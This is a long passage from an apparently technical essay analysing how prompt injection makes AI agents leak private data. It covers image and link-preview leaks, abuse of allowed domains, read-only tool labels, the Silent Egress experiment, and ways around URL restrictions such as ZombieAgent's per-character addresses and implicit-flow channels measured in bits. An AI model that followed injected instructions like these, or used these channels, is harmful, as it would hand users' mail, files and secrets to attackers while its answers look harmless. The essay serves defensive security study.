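Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce regained control of the domain and began restricting its agents' output to trusted addresses. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates the restriction to 8 September. The expired domain may not have been the only weak entry on the list, which also permitted every address under amazonaws.com, where Amazon's cloud customers host their own content.

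A host run by a trusted company can also deliver data to an attacker. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes such a leak in Superhuman, a mail program with an AI assistant. Superhuman's policy permitted docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. Anyone can create a form there, and a form can accept a response contained in the web address. When the assistant produced an image with such an address, the browser tried to load the image and thereby submitted the user's mail to the attacker's form.

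The user had only asked for a summary of recent mail and did not have to open the attacker's email. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several sensitive emails in a single answer and, in another test, parts of more than 40 emails. It reported the problem on 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features three days later and had released further fixes by 12 January 2026, when PromptArmor published its findings.

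In April 2026, PromptArmor reported to OpenAI that the same use of Google Forms worked against Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which had recently gained features for everyday office work. According to PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, OpenAI has fixed this too.

SearchLeak used a relay, as EchoLeak had a year earlier. Copilot's policy permitted Bing, which can fetch a picture from a given address to search for similar ones. The address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the private data, so Bing's server sent the data to the attacker when it requested the picture.

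A list of trusted hosts specifies where the browser may connect, but a leak depends on who can read the requested URL after it arrives. For a Google form, this is the person who created the form. For a request through Bing, it includes whoever owns the server that Bing contacts. The people who can read the URL can also change without anyone editing the list, if a domain expires or a host adds a feature that stores or forwards requests.

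Limiting the list to a vendor's own hosts, as Reddy and Gujral advise, does not fully solve this, since Teams and Bing both belong to Microsoft. A host is safe to list only if no outsider can receive what the browser sends there. That is much easier to establish for a server that only delivers a vendor's own icons than for a search engine.

### Image proxies and preview settings

Some clients load outside images through a proxy, a vendor server that fetches each picture and passes it to the browser. The proxy hides the user's network address from the outside site, but not the data in the image's address, because it has to request that address to fetch the picture. A proxy that fetches any address the model writes can therefore relay data to an outside site, like the Teams service in EchoLeak. PromptArmor warned that Notion's image servers must not offer a way around Notion's content security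 policy.

Reddy and Gujral suggest a proxy that accepts only addresses with a valid signature and an expiry time. They expect this to block EchoLeak, but did not test it. Whether it works would depend largely on how the vendor decides which addresses to sign, because a server that signed every address in the model's answer would also sign the attacker's. A proxy could instead refuse addresses that were not already public, as OpenAI does for links its agent opens.

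A simpler remedy for link previews is to switch them off. After PromptArmor changed OpenClaw's setting for previews in Telegram, its test site no longer received any data. But the setting covers only one agent in one app, and the user has to know that it matters. PromptArmor would like messaging companies to offer such settings for individual chats or channels, so people could keep previews in their conversations with each other. Even with previews off, the data would still leak if the user clicked the link.

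Even identifying the client that needs protecting can be hard. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, describes a leak through an agent that works across Microsoft's office programs. Cowork normally asks for approval before it sends an email or a Teams message, but it did not ask when the only recipient was its own user, and users could not change this. Such a message could contain an external image, which Outlook or Teams loaded when the user opened the message, so securing Cowork's own chat window would not have prevented the leak.

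Unlike in the earlier cases, the agent called a tool that sends data. But an analyst could reasonably not label that tool a sink if it can send only to the user, who is not an outsider.

The leak also exposed more data than fits in a web address, because the image's address carried download links to complete files. Cowork can create such links, and anyone who has one can download the file without logging in. The attack used a five-line malicious passage in an instruction file that the user had uploaded, and it succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Administrators can block such downloads in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but this also stops users from opening the affected files in the Word or Excel apps.

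### The case for calling this a web bug

One could reasonably object that these are ordinary website flaws, and that a tool graph has no more reason to include them than to include weak passwords. Varonis notes that server-side request forgery has been around for more than a decade, and that attacks that exploit the timing of output filters are well documented. Expired domains are not specific to AI either. Vendors fixed several of the leaks by changing their websites, without making the model immune to injection. A competent web security review could have found many of the leaks.

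However, the agent makes these flaws much easier to exploit. In a traditional web attack, the attacker has to get his own markup onto the page, which websites have long experience in preventing. With an agent, the attacker can write ordinary sentences, and the model produces the markup and fills in the private data. Varonis argues that the old flaws in SearchLeak would have been useless without the injected instruction, because the attacker could not have put an image into the answer.

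Some of the leaks involve no obvious bug. Link previews worked as messaging companies intended, and were fairly safe when people wrote the links, since a person is unlikely to put the contents of their own mailbox into a stranger's web address. PromptArmor describes the Cowork leak as a risk of the system's design rather than a specific bug, because each capability is harmless in isolation. Toxic flow analysis is meant to find such dangerous combinations of harmless parts. When a researcher reported image leaks in Google's programming tool Antigravity in November 2025, Google classified the behaviour as intended, according to Willison.

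The objection is right about who should fix most of these leaks, but the graph's count of zero is still wrong. OpenClaw can leak data through Telegram when link previews are on but not when they are off, even though its tools and their labels are the same in both cases. A graph of tools and labels therefore gives the same result for both cases and is wrong about one of them.

The maker of a scanner could address this by stating the assumption that no client or messaging service contacts an outside server because of something the model wrote. The result would then be correct for clients that meet the assumption, and web engineers would know what to check. Alternatively, the maker could add the client to the graph as a node. If the maker does neither, a user has no reason to take zero findings as evidence that the agent cannot leak data.

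### When the agent's own tool makes the request

A request in the attacker's log may not have come from the client. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that closely resembles SearchLeak. After the user clicked a link to Microsoft's site, Copilot read mail from the user's connected Gmail account, and its built-in function for fetching web pages sent the data to the attacker's server as part of a web address. Blocking images in the browser would therefore not have helped. The attack finished even if the user closed the page immediately. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026.

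Researchers have kept finding ways to steal data from Copilot. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 5 December 2026) reports three more, known together as ReLeak.

Some products have had both kinds of leak. Superhuman's assistant could send mail to an attacker by displaying an image or by opening a web page. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes the same two routes in Rovo, the agent in Atlassian's workplace software. PromptArmor reported them on 23 May 2026, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August. Blocking outside images in Rovo would close only one route, because its tool for opening web pages could still send the same data.

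## Tools labelled read-only that still send data

The functions that Copilot and Rovo used to open web pages did not change anything belonging to the user, so most people would call them read-only. That term conflates integrity (using the tool changes nothing) with confidentiality (no outsider learns anything private from its use).

Let *s* be the state of the user's files, mail and accounts before a call, and *s*′ their state afterwards. A tool preserves integrity if *s*′ = *s* for every call. It preserves confidentiality if using it never makes V(*x*) differ from V(*y*), where *x* and *y* are different private data and V is again everything the outside observer sees. A test of integrity gives no information about confidentiality, because it compares the user's data before and after one call and not the observer's view across two runs.

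In the office assistant, fetch_page preserves integrity but not confidentiality. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent request a page on an outsider's server, with the name of the employee's bank in the address. The request leaves the employee's mail, files and contacts unchanged, but the outsider can read the bank's name in the server's log. By contrast, save_note doesn't preserve integrity, since it changes the employee's notes, but no outsider sees the change during that session.

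### What the protocol's annotations mean

Since March 2025, MCP has let servers annotate their tools with short machine-readable statements about how each tool behaves. Model Context Protocol (2026), a review of these annotations by the project's maintainers, lists four yes-or-no hints. The two relevant here are readOnlyHint, which indicates whether a tool leaves its environment unmodified, and openWorldHint, which indicates whether it deals with outside entities. The other two indicate whether a change is destructive and whether repeating a call is safe.

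*Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for one of the Model Context Protocol's official developer kits, is stricter about read-only tools: "They don't create, update, or delete data in any system." Taken literally, this would exclude almost every tool that fetches web pages, because web servers usually add a log entry for each request.

Few people seem to take the read-only label literally. PolicyLayer, which publishes risk ratings for tools, puts a web search tool in its "Read" category, rates it low risk and calls such tools generally safe to allow by default. The source code of a web crawler's tool server, published on Docs.rs, marks one tool as not read-only, but a comment gives the reason as starting a crawl creating a job on the server, not disclosure to the crawled sites.

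openWorldHint is closer to what an analyst needs. The developer kit's documentation gives web search as an example of an open world and memory access as a closed one, so fetch_page would count as open. But the maintainers suggest that clients scrutinise an open-world tool's output for untrusted content. This treats the hint mainly as a label for untrusted sources, although the same tool can also be a sink.

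The open-world hint is also too broad to replace a sink label. *Tool Annotations*, from the sales-software company Outreach, marks all the company's tools as open-world because they contact Outreach's own servers. By that standard, a tool that looks up a customer record with a known supplier gets the same value as one that sends a request to any address a stranger suggests. The maintainers acknowledge that "external" might mean outside the company's network or outside the user's machine, depending on where the server runs.

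### Trust in the hints

A malicious server can also mislabel its tools. The November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the maintainers' review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered during the original discussion how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. As a compromise, the specification lets each client decide how much weight to give such annotations. Most clients trust every server the user has installed.

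The maker of fetch_page, however, can truthfully set readOnlyHint to true, and the employee can be right to trust the maker, but the tool will still send private data to whoever owns the requested server. The trust rule protects against false hints, and this hint is true as most developers understand it. The maintainers say that anyone who needs a guarantee against exfiltration should use network controls or a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach) rather than a hint.

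### Clients that skip the approval prompt

The maintainers' example of what a client can do with a read-only hint is to skip the confirmation dialog. Some clients do this, though not all:

- Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's programming agent, gained an approval mode called "writes" in July 2026. Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode*, explains that tools declaring themselves read-only run without interruption, while every other tool triggers a prompt.
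- ChatGPT's developer mode asks the user to confirm write actions by default and relies on readOnlyHint to recognise reads. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, it treats a tool without the hint as a write.
- The code editor VS Code has an older system for running agents, due for removal in February 2027, in which the hint affects whether the editor asks before a call. For the newer system, VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* warns developers not to assume that readOnlyHint bypasses approval.

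ChatGPT's settings for connected apps, such as a mail account, include a similar option called "Allow read actions", under which ChatGPT reads without asking and asks before making changes. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists exposing sensitive information as a reason for extra review, separately from affecting another service or being hard to undo. But this option sorts actions only by whether they make changes.

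If the office assistant ran under a rule like the one in Codex's "writes" mode, the employee would have to approve every call to save_note, even to save a shopping list, but no calls to fetch_page. The agent could therefore send a line of the employee's mail to a stranger without a prompt. The protocol treats a tool with no annotations as one that may make destructive changes, so a developer who annotates fetch_page as read-only removes a prompt that would otherwise have appeared.

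Attackers can also get around approval in ways other than skipped prompts. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, examined eight widely used programming agents and exfiltrated data from four of them without user approval. They combined several security flaws, so their result does not measure how much harm the read-only exemption causes by itself.

### Who can observe a read

Whether a read discloses anything depends on who is watching. The side effects of ordinary reading reach quite different people.

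| Side effect | Who can observe it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Page request | The owner of the web server | The requested address and the time |
| Search query | The search company | The words of the query |
| Name lookup | Whoever runs the name servers that handle it | The name of the server the agent wants to reach |
| Read receipt | The sender of the message | That someone opened it, and when |
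| Usage log | The service's operator and anyone who can see the account's records | Which calls the agent made |
| Automatic preview of an address the user mentions | The owner of the page | That someone asked about the page |

A name lookup can leak data even if a firewall blocks the page request that follows. To contact a server, a program first asks the domain name system (DNS) for the numerical address that matches the server's name. This query normally reaches a name server responsible for the domain, which the domain's owner can run. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore receive any private data included in the server's name.

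The people who can read usage logs tend to be closer to the user. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a database query tool that labels every query as coming through the tool server and charges it to the customer's project. A colleague with access to the project's records could learn that an agent had been querying the database, even if the queries changed nothing. This is a leak only if the colleague was not entitled to know.

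A tool may not have one correct sink label. Suppose the employee's mail mentions a disease, and the agent searches the web for it. The search company is presumably not the attacker, so the search tool is not a sink under TF001. But if the search company is the observer, the same query violates noninterference. An analyst therefore has to name the observer before labelling the search tool. If the tool also opens the pages it finds, the owners of those pages become observers too.

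The same distinction arises in web development. ZAP, a scanner for flaws in websites, has a rule for requests whose destination an attacker can influence. Its advice to developers is to reject such destinations even when the requests are "read-only".

### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a web page could make an agent send out a secret while the agent's answer to the user looked harmless. The user always asked for a summary of a page, and the agent's program automatically fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the model's context. This preview was of a link in the user's request, unlike the previews in messaging apps, which are of links in the agent's answer. The preview brought in the attacker's instruction, and the model then sent the secret by making a web request with its own tool.

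The researchers ran everything on their own machines with qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. They gave it a minimal system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and placed the secret directly in its context. The injected instruction appeared in one of four parts of the page, and the agent reached the page directly or through redirects. The attack sent the secret in one request or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

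The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the runs with injected text, or 88% (the abstract gives a probability of about 0.89). In 95% of these successful attacks the final answer was harmless, so checking only the answer would have missed them. The agent never contacted the server in 120 control runs with ordinary pages, so the injected text very likely caused the requests.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. By the paper's figures, the agent contacted the attacker in 238 of 240 runs when it had to send one request, and in 185 of 240 when it had to send four. Splitting also made each request harder to recognise, as the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable secret data fell from 97% to 26%. The paper gives 16% for the first three requests, which cannot be right. That figure counts any run in which at least one of the three contained secret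 data, so it cannot be lower than the figure for the first request alone. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its exact size is doubtful.

Lan and colleagues then tested defences on the version of the attack that put the instruction in the body of the page and sent the secret in one request. They ran each condition 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
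|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 57% | 57% |
| List of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The tags made no difference by themselves, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models rely more on how text sounds than on how it is tagged. When the tags were added to the warning, there were three fewer leaks out of 30, too small a difference to show that the tags helped.

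The list of allowed domains gives the clearest result. The model tried to send the secret in every run, and the surrounding program stopped it every time. This was inevitable because the attacker's domain was not on the list, but it shows the advantage of a check that works even when the model has been completely fooled.

The other perfect scores are less convincing. The filter for suspicious addresses looks for a handful of words, and the address in the paper's example of the attack contains one of them. A real attacker would choose an address without them. The model also made far fewer attempts with the two content filters, although a filter that inspects requests after the model has written them should not affect what the model tries to do. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when monitoring is active, but they do not explain how it would know about the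 monitoring.

### What one small model can show

Testing a single small model is enough to show that a graph can miss a leak. If an agent can send a secret through a web request while giving the user a normal summary, a graph that does not label the web tool as a sink is wrong about that agent. Whether this happens in 88% of runs or 8% makes little difference to that conclusion.

The rate itself does not apply to commercial products. In the test, the secret was already in the context, whereas the office assistant would first have to find something worth stealing with read_inbox or search_files. A real product may also clean up the pages it fetches, and its model may have been trained to resist prompt injection. Lan and colleagues tested no proprietary systems, citing terms of service and legal risk.

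The paper argues that its results may understate the danger, because better models follow instructions more reliably and use tools more competently. That is possible, but developers also train newer models to resist injections, with some success. The paper calls its rates a lower bound because the injected text was simple, but it also describes the set-up as deliberately favourable to the attacker. Errors are therefore likely in both directions, so the 88% rate is not a bound on rates outside the experiment.

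The experiment also covered only ordinary web requests. Lan and colleagues did not test for leaks through name lookups or the timing of requests, so a program that passed all their tests could still leak data through either.

### An approved destination where the attacker has an account

A list of allowed domains worked in the experiment because the attacker's server was clearly not on it. Lan and colleagues warn that real attackers can use compromised sites or redirects from trusted ones. In the Claude Cowork case of January 2026, the attacker needed only an account with a service on the list.

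PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days after Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, as a research preview. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a Word file that posed as instructions for analysing property, of the kind people share online. The file contained an injected instruction in text too small and pale to see.

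When the user asked for an analysis, the agent followed the hidden instruction and uploaded a loan estimate to Anthropic's own file storage service. It used the attacker's access key, which was in the injected text, so the file went to the attacker's account, where he could ask Claude questions about it. The file included financial figures and parts of social security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval.

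Cowork ran the command inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could contact only the approved domains. The tool for running commands was still a sink, though an analyst who knew about this restriction might reasonably have decided otherwise. The access key determined who could read the file, so a program that rejected every key except the user's own could have blocked this upload and still let Cowork use the service.

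PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, leaked customer records by the same route. Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on 16 January that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine. *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, a post on the personal blog Rentier Digital, describes the update as a partial fix made in mid-February that did not solve the allowlist problem.

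### Correcting the label

Toxic flow analysis can be defended against most of this criticism, because a tool like fetch_page should have had a sink label from the start. The method allows an analyst to give it one. For the theft by support ticket that Zenity Labs demonstrated in the code editor Cursor, Snyk Labs' *What is the "Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click" vulnerability?* (2025) counts the agent's ability to make web requests as the public sink.

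Failing to label such a tool as a sink is an easy mistake to make when applying the graph, not an inherent limit of the graph. Invariant Labs' reference gives fetching a web page as its example of an untrusted content tool, while its examples of sinks are writing to a public repository and sending a WhatsApp message. Snyk uses AI classifiers to label tools, and a classifier could mislabel a tool described as "read-only", just as a person could.

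The scanner would at first have missed the leak in the Cursor case for another reason. It covered only tools from servers the user had installed, and Cursor's web access was built in. Snyk then added an option to include Cursor's built-in tools.

With the label corrected, the office assistant again has six findings without post_to_channel. If the employee keeps post_to_channel, there are two sinks and 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 findings, so removing it now halves the count instead of bringing it to zero.

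### Every browsing agent gets a warning

The correction produces a finding for most sets of tools that include fetch_page. Because fetch_page can both bring in a stranger's text and send data out, it supplies two of the three labels, and any private source completes the toxic flow. For example, an agent with only fetch_page and read_contacts now gets a finding. Of the 16 subsets of the remaining five tools that include fetch_page, 14 contain a toxic flow. The other two, fetch_page alone and fetch_page with save_note, give the agent no private data to read.

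A scanner with correct labels therefore warns about every agent that can browse freely and read private data, which includes most useful office assistants. It gives the same warning whether an agent can load any address or, like OpenAI's, only addresses that an independent crawler has already seen. It also warns about agents limited to a few fixed addresses, which cannot contain words from the user's mail, although the agent's choice of address can still reveal something. Because the warning is the same for all these products, it does little to help a security team decide which one to buy.

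More detailed annotations might help. GitHub and OpenAI have jointly proposed annotations for trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps in the existing ones while running MCP in their own products. In March 2026 the proposal was still a draft, one of five open proposals for new annotations or related features. But more detailed annotations would still describe what a tool can do, whereas the two browsing agents above differ in what the surrounding program lets them do.

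The maintainers' review mentions that such a program could block open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. In the office assistant, this rule would remove the edges from read_inbox, search_files and read_contacts to fetch_page, and the six findings would correctly disappear. However, an employee who received a supplier's quote by email could no longer ask the agent to read the quote and then check the supplier's website. If the program asked for approval instead of blocking the request, the employee could finish the task, but would have to judge whether a long web address contained anything from the mailbox.

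## Information carried by the choice among fixed actions

An agent that can open only web addresses from a fixed list cannot copy the user's mail into a request, but it still chooses which address to open. If that choice depends on the mail, the owner of the server can learn something private from which address the agent requests.

### Explicit and implicit flow

Leaks of this kind are much older than AI agents. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, distinguished two ways in which information can move through a program. In an explicit flow, the program copies a value, or something it computed from the value, to another place. In an implicit flow, the value only determines whether some other operation runs. Their example is a program of two lines, in which x is either 0 or 1:

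```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

At the end of the program, y always equals x, even though the program never copies x into y and assigns only the constants 1 and 0. If x is 0, the second line sets y to 0. If x is 1, the second line does nothing and y stays 1, so anyone who can see y learns x from the missing assignment.

Denning and Denning put constants in the lowest security class because a number such as 99 reveals nothing by itself. A check of only the assigned values would therefore accept both lines. Their method also compares the security class of the condition with that of every variable set inside the conditional. A compiler can apply the method before the program runs, and it rejects the program if x is confidential and y is not.

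Denning and Denning's method also rejects some harmless programs. No procedure can decide for every program whether a forbidden flow will ever occur, so the method rejects any program whose text contains one, even in a branch that can never run.

The office assistant leaks in the same way when it opens one of two fixed pages depending on whether the inbox contains a job offer. The two addresses correspond to the constants 0 and 1, and the presence of a job offer corresponds to x. One page is enough if the assistant opens it only when there is an offer, because an outsider who knows when the assistant runs can infer from a missing request that there is no offer.

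A compiler can read the condition that decides a program's branch, but an agent's condition isn't written down. The branching happens inside the model's weights, as Cai, Wen and colleagues point out in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026). They study how a stranger's text, rather than private data, influences an agent's actions. The difficulty is the same in both cases, because the text that caused a tool call may leave no trace in the call.

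To check whether suspect text influenced a tool call, Cai and colleagues' auditing program removes or replaces the text and tests whether the agent would still make the call. This resembles noninterference, which also compares two runs. On their own benchmark, the program detected several kinds of flow considerably better than a label-based system did.

### What labels cannot distinguish

Labels on the tool or its arguments cannot distinguish this assistant from one that chooses between the same two pages based on the time of day. Both have the same tools and take every argument from the same public list, but only the first leaks.

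This argument assumes that a tool's label never changes. A program could instead treat fetch_page as a sink only after the agent has read private data, which would avoid false alarms in sessions where the agent only browses. But once the agent has read the inbox, the program would treat both versions as leaking.

This reasoning also assumes that a tool argument's label depends on where its text came from. A stricter system could label each address with everything the model had read before choosing it. This is close to Denning and Denning's check, with the model's whole context as the condition. It would catch the job-offer leak, but it would also mark every address as private after a single call to read_inbox. Cai and colleagues criticise their label-based baseline for a similar reason, since it flags any agent that reads a web page and then writes a report, even one doing ordinary research.

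A third assumption is that the outsider can tell the two requests apart. If both pages are on a server whose log he cannot read, and he cannot watch the network, he learns nothing from the choice. An analyst could record whether he can distinguish the requests, but that depends on the outsider and the server, not on the tool.

Labels can therefore show that a choice might depend on private data, but not whether it does. Another assumption in this argument is that the list of addresses existed before the agent read anything private. Vendors have tried to guarantee this in several ways.

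### ShadowLeak and the ban on changing addresses

ShadowLeak was an ordinary explicit flow. Gabi Nakibly, Zvika Babo and Maor Uziel of the security company Radware found it in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web or the user's mailbox and writes a report. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* explains that the attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a report on the inbox, the agent found an employee's name and home address in it, put them in a URL on the attacker's server, and requested that URL.

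The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it left no evidence on the user's employer's network. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware had not seen anyone use it in a real attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a similar email from 2025, which worked 50% of the time in testing.

OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to modify web addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as it had received it, even if told to add something. This prevents the explicit flow, because the model cannot copy private data into an address it cannot change.

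### ZombieAgent

Babo found a way around OpenAI's rule against changing URLs and reported it on 26 September 2025. In the attack that Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes, the attacker's email contained a set of ready-made URLs, each standing for a letter, a digit or a space. The agent leaked a private string by opening the URLs that matched its characters, and the attacker could reconstruct the string from his server's log. The agent obeyed the rule because it never changed a URL.

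ZombieAgent could also store rules in ChatGPT's memory that made ChatGPT leak data in later conversations. It could spread by email too, because the agent could send addresses from the inbox to the attacker, whose server would then send the same malicious email to those addresses.

Radware reports a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but does not give the number of attempts. OpenAI released a fix on 16 December, according to SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026.

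The ban on changing addresses still let a stranger supply them, and it did not restrict how the agent chose among them.

### OpenAI's index of public addresses

The index of already public URLs that OpenAI described on 28 January 2026 deals with the first weakness. A set of URLs that an attacker invents for one email would normally be missing from the index, because OpenAI's crawler would not have seen them.

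OpenAI calls the wider mechanism Safe Url. It covers pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and both searches and page visits in Deep Research.

In March 2026, OpenAI described Safe Url as a way to detect when information from a conversation would reach a third party. That claim is broader than an index of public addresses can support. If an address was public before the conversation, nobody wrote the user's data into it during the conversation, but the data may still have determined which address the agent chose. OpenAI's January announcement was more precise because it limited the guarantee to leaks through the address itself.

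In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger points out that a large website or blog probably already has at least 36 pages in the index, enough to use a different page for each letter and digit. An attacker could use thousands of pages to represent a larger vocabulary. Rehberger described the basic idea in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges it in its technical paper.

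Rehberger still considers the index a significant improvement, because it makes attacks more complex. He also warns that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of a product. OpenAI had already left an earlier check, introduced in December 2023, out of its Mac and iPhone apps.

### Links that Claude followed

Anthropic put a similar restriction on web_fetch, a tool that lets its Claude models read web pages, when it released the tool to developers in September 2025 (Willison, 2025). Claude could not construct addresses itself. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, it could open an address that the user had provided or that an earlier search or fetched page had returned. Anthropic warned that some risk of exfiltration remained.

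Ayush Paul found a way to exploit the permission to follow links on fetched pages. Willison (2026) describes how Paul built a website that pretended to require AI assistants to identify their users. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following links, one letter at a time. It knew these details from its memory of earlier conversations. The site showed these pages only to Claude's fetching program, so a person who visited it would not have seen the attack.

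In this case, the list of permitted addresses was not fixed in advance, because each page Claude opened could offer new links that depended on its previous choice. Each new address was one letter longer than the last, so the private name ended up in an address, although the attacker's server had written that address and Claude had only selected it. A filter that searched outgoing addresses for the user's name might have caught this attack, but not ZombieAgent, whose addresses each stood for a single character.

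Anthropic told Paul it had already found the problem internally. By mid-July 2026, it had stopped web_fetch from following links that appeared only on pages the tool had fetched. This closes the gap but makes the tool less useful for reading a manual or an archive that spans many linked pages.

Before this repair, Anthropic's documentation also permitted addresses from the results of tools that a developer had added. If a developer had combined web_fetch with read_inbox, a stranger could have supplied the permitted addresses by email, as in ZombieAgent. An attacker can therefore supply addresses that satisfy a rule against constructed addresses.

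### How many bits a choice carries

The size of such a leak can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice among *N* pages carries at most log₂ *N* bits, which is 5.17 bits for 36 pages and 9.97 bits for 1,000.

*L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, points out that this limit holds no matter how much private data the agent read before choosing. An agent that reads a company's entire payroll and then picks one of 256 options reveals at most eight bits.

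A random string of nine letters and digits has 36⁹ possible values, or about 100 trillion, so it contains 9 × 5.17 = 46.5 bits. An agent can convey it in nine page visits if it chooses each page from a set of 36, or in five if it chooses from 1,000.

In *The Read-Only Lie*, a post on a personal blog, dyb writes that Paul's site offered 27 links per page, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. Each choice could carry 4.75 bits, and dyb estimates a total of about 143 bits for some 30 choices. This total is an upper limit, because the names of people, cities and companies are easier to guess than random letters and so contain less information than random strings of the same length.

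An agent can also reveal information without choosing between addresses. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares six signals that a website can observe:

- whether a request arrives at all, which carries one bit
- which of *k* addresses the agent requests, which carries log₂ *k* bits
- how many requests it makes, which carries log₂ *k* bits if the site can distinguish *k* different counts
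- the order in which it visits *k* pages, which carries up to log₂(*k*!) bits
- how long it waits before a request, which carries log₂ *k* bits for *k* distinguishable delays
- how much data it downloads, which carries log₂ *k* bits for *k* distinguishable sizes

The choice of address was the most practical signal. The number and order of requests also depend on how the agent plans its work, delays vary with the network, and the size signal works only if the agent can download part of a file. The theoretical limit on how much information the order can carry is high, but an attacker may not be able to get close to it.

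### Caching and limits on visits

Rehberger suggests two further defences. The agent's program could keep a copy of each page and reuse it for a few minutes (caching), or it could refuse to open the same address twice in one session. The server would then receive at most one request for each address until the cached copy expired or the session ended.

Suppose 36 pages are available and the outsider cannot see the order of the requests. Each page is then either in his log or not, which gives 2³⁶ possible logs and a limit of 36 bits. If he can see the order, he can distinguish every ordering of every subset of the pages. The number of possible logs is

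36!/36! + 36!/35! + … + 36!/0! ≈ *e* × 36!

where *e* is about 2.718. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 139.5, so the limit is 139.5 bits. It would be 138.1 bits if the agent had to visit all 36 pages.

A ban on repeat visits therefore reduces the limit below the 46.5 bits in a random nine-character string only if it also hides the order of visits. Embrace The Red notes that requests may arrive out of order, which makes the attack harder, but a defender cannot count on this because an agent that waits for each page before requesting the next will usually produce a log in the right order.

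A password may leak even if an outsider cannot see the order in which the agent visits pages. About 34% of random nine-character strings contain no repeated character, so an agent could spell them out while visiting no page more than once. The outsider would still learn which nine characters the password contained and would have at most 9! = 362,880 arrangements to try, which a computer can do quickly if nothing limits the number of guesses.

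These defences also become weaker as the number of pages grows. The table gives the maximum information in bits under different rules.

| Rule | 36 pages | 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one visit | 5.17 | 9.97 |
| Exactly five visits, repeats allowed, order visible | 25.8 | 49.8 |
| Each page at most once, order hidden | 36 | 1,000 |
| Each page at most once, order visible | 139.5 | about 8,531 |

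If an agent can visit each of 1,000 pages at most once, its choice of pages can leak far more than a password, even if the order of visits is hidden. Limiting the total number of visits is more effective, because the amount of information then grows only with the logarithm of the number of pages. But five visits to a set of 1,000 pages can still carry a random nine-character string. Anthropic lets developers limit the number of fetches, though its documentation gave no default limit.

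A vendor could prevent the leak more completely by giving the agent a copy of the page that the crawler had saved before the conversation, because the website would then receive no request. But the agent could not get current prices or news, or read pages that the crawler had not saved.

### Whether slow leaks matter

These channels are probably too slow to be worth an attacker's trouble when the secret is a long document. A text of 10,000 random letters and digits contains about 51,700 bits, so sending it would take almost 5,200 page visits, each chosen from a set of 1,000 pages. Ordinary prose compresses better but would still take a great many visits. By comparison, the image leak in the mail program Superhuman carried the full text of several emails in a single answer.

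Slow leaks are also easier to notice. dyb suggests watching for a rapid series of requests to one website, each to an address one character longer than the last, as in Paul's attack. This detector would need careful tuning, because an agent reading documentation page by page can produce a similar pattern. It would also miss a leak that needs only one or two requests.

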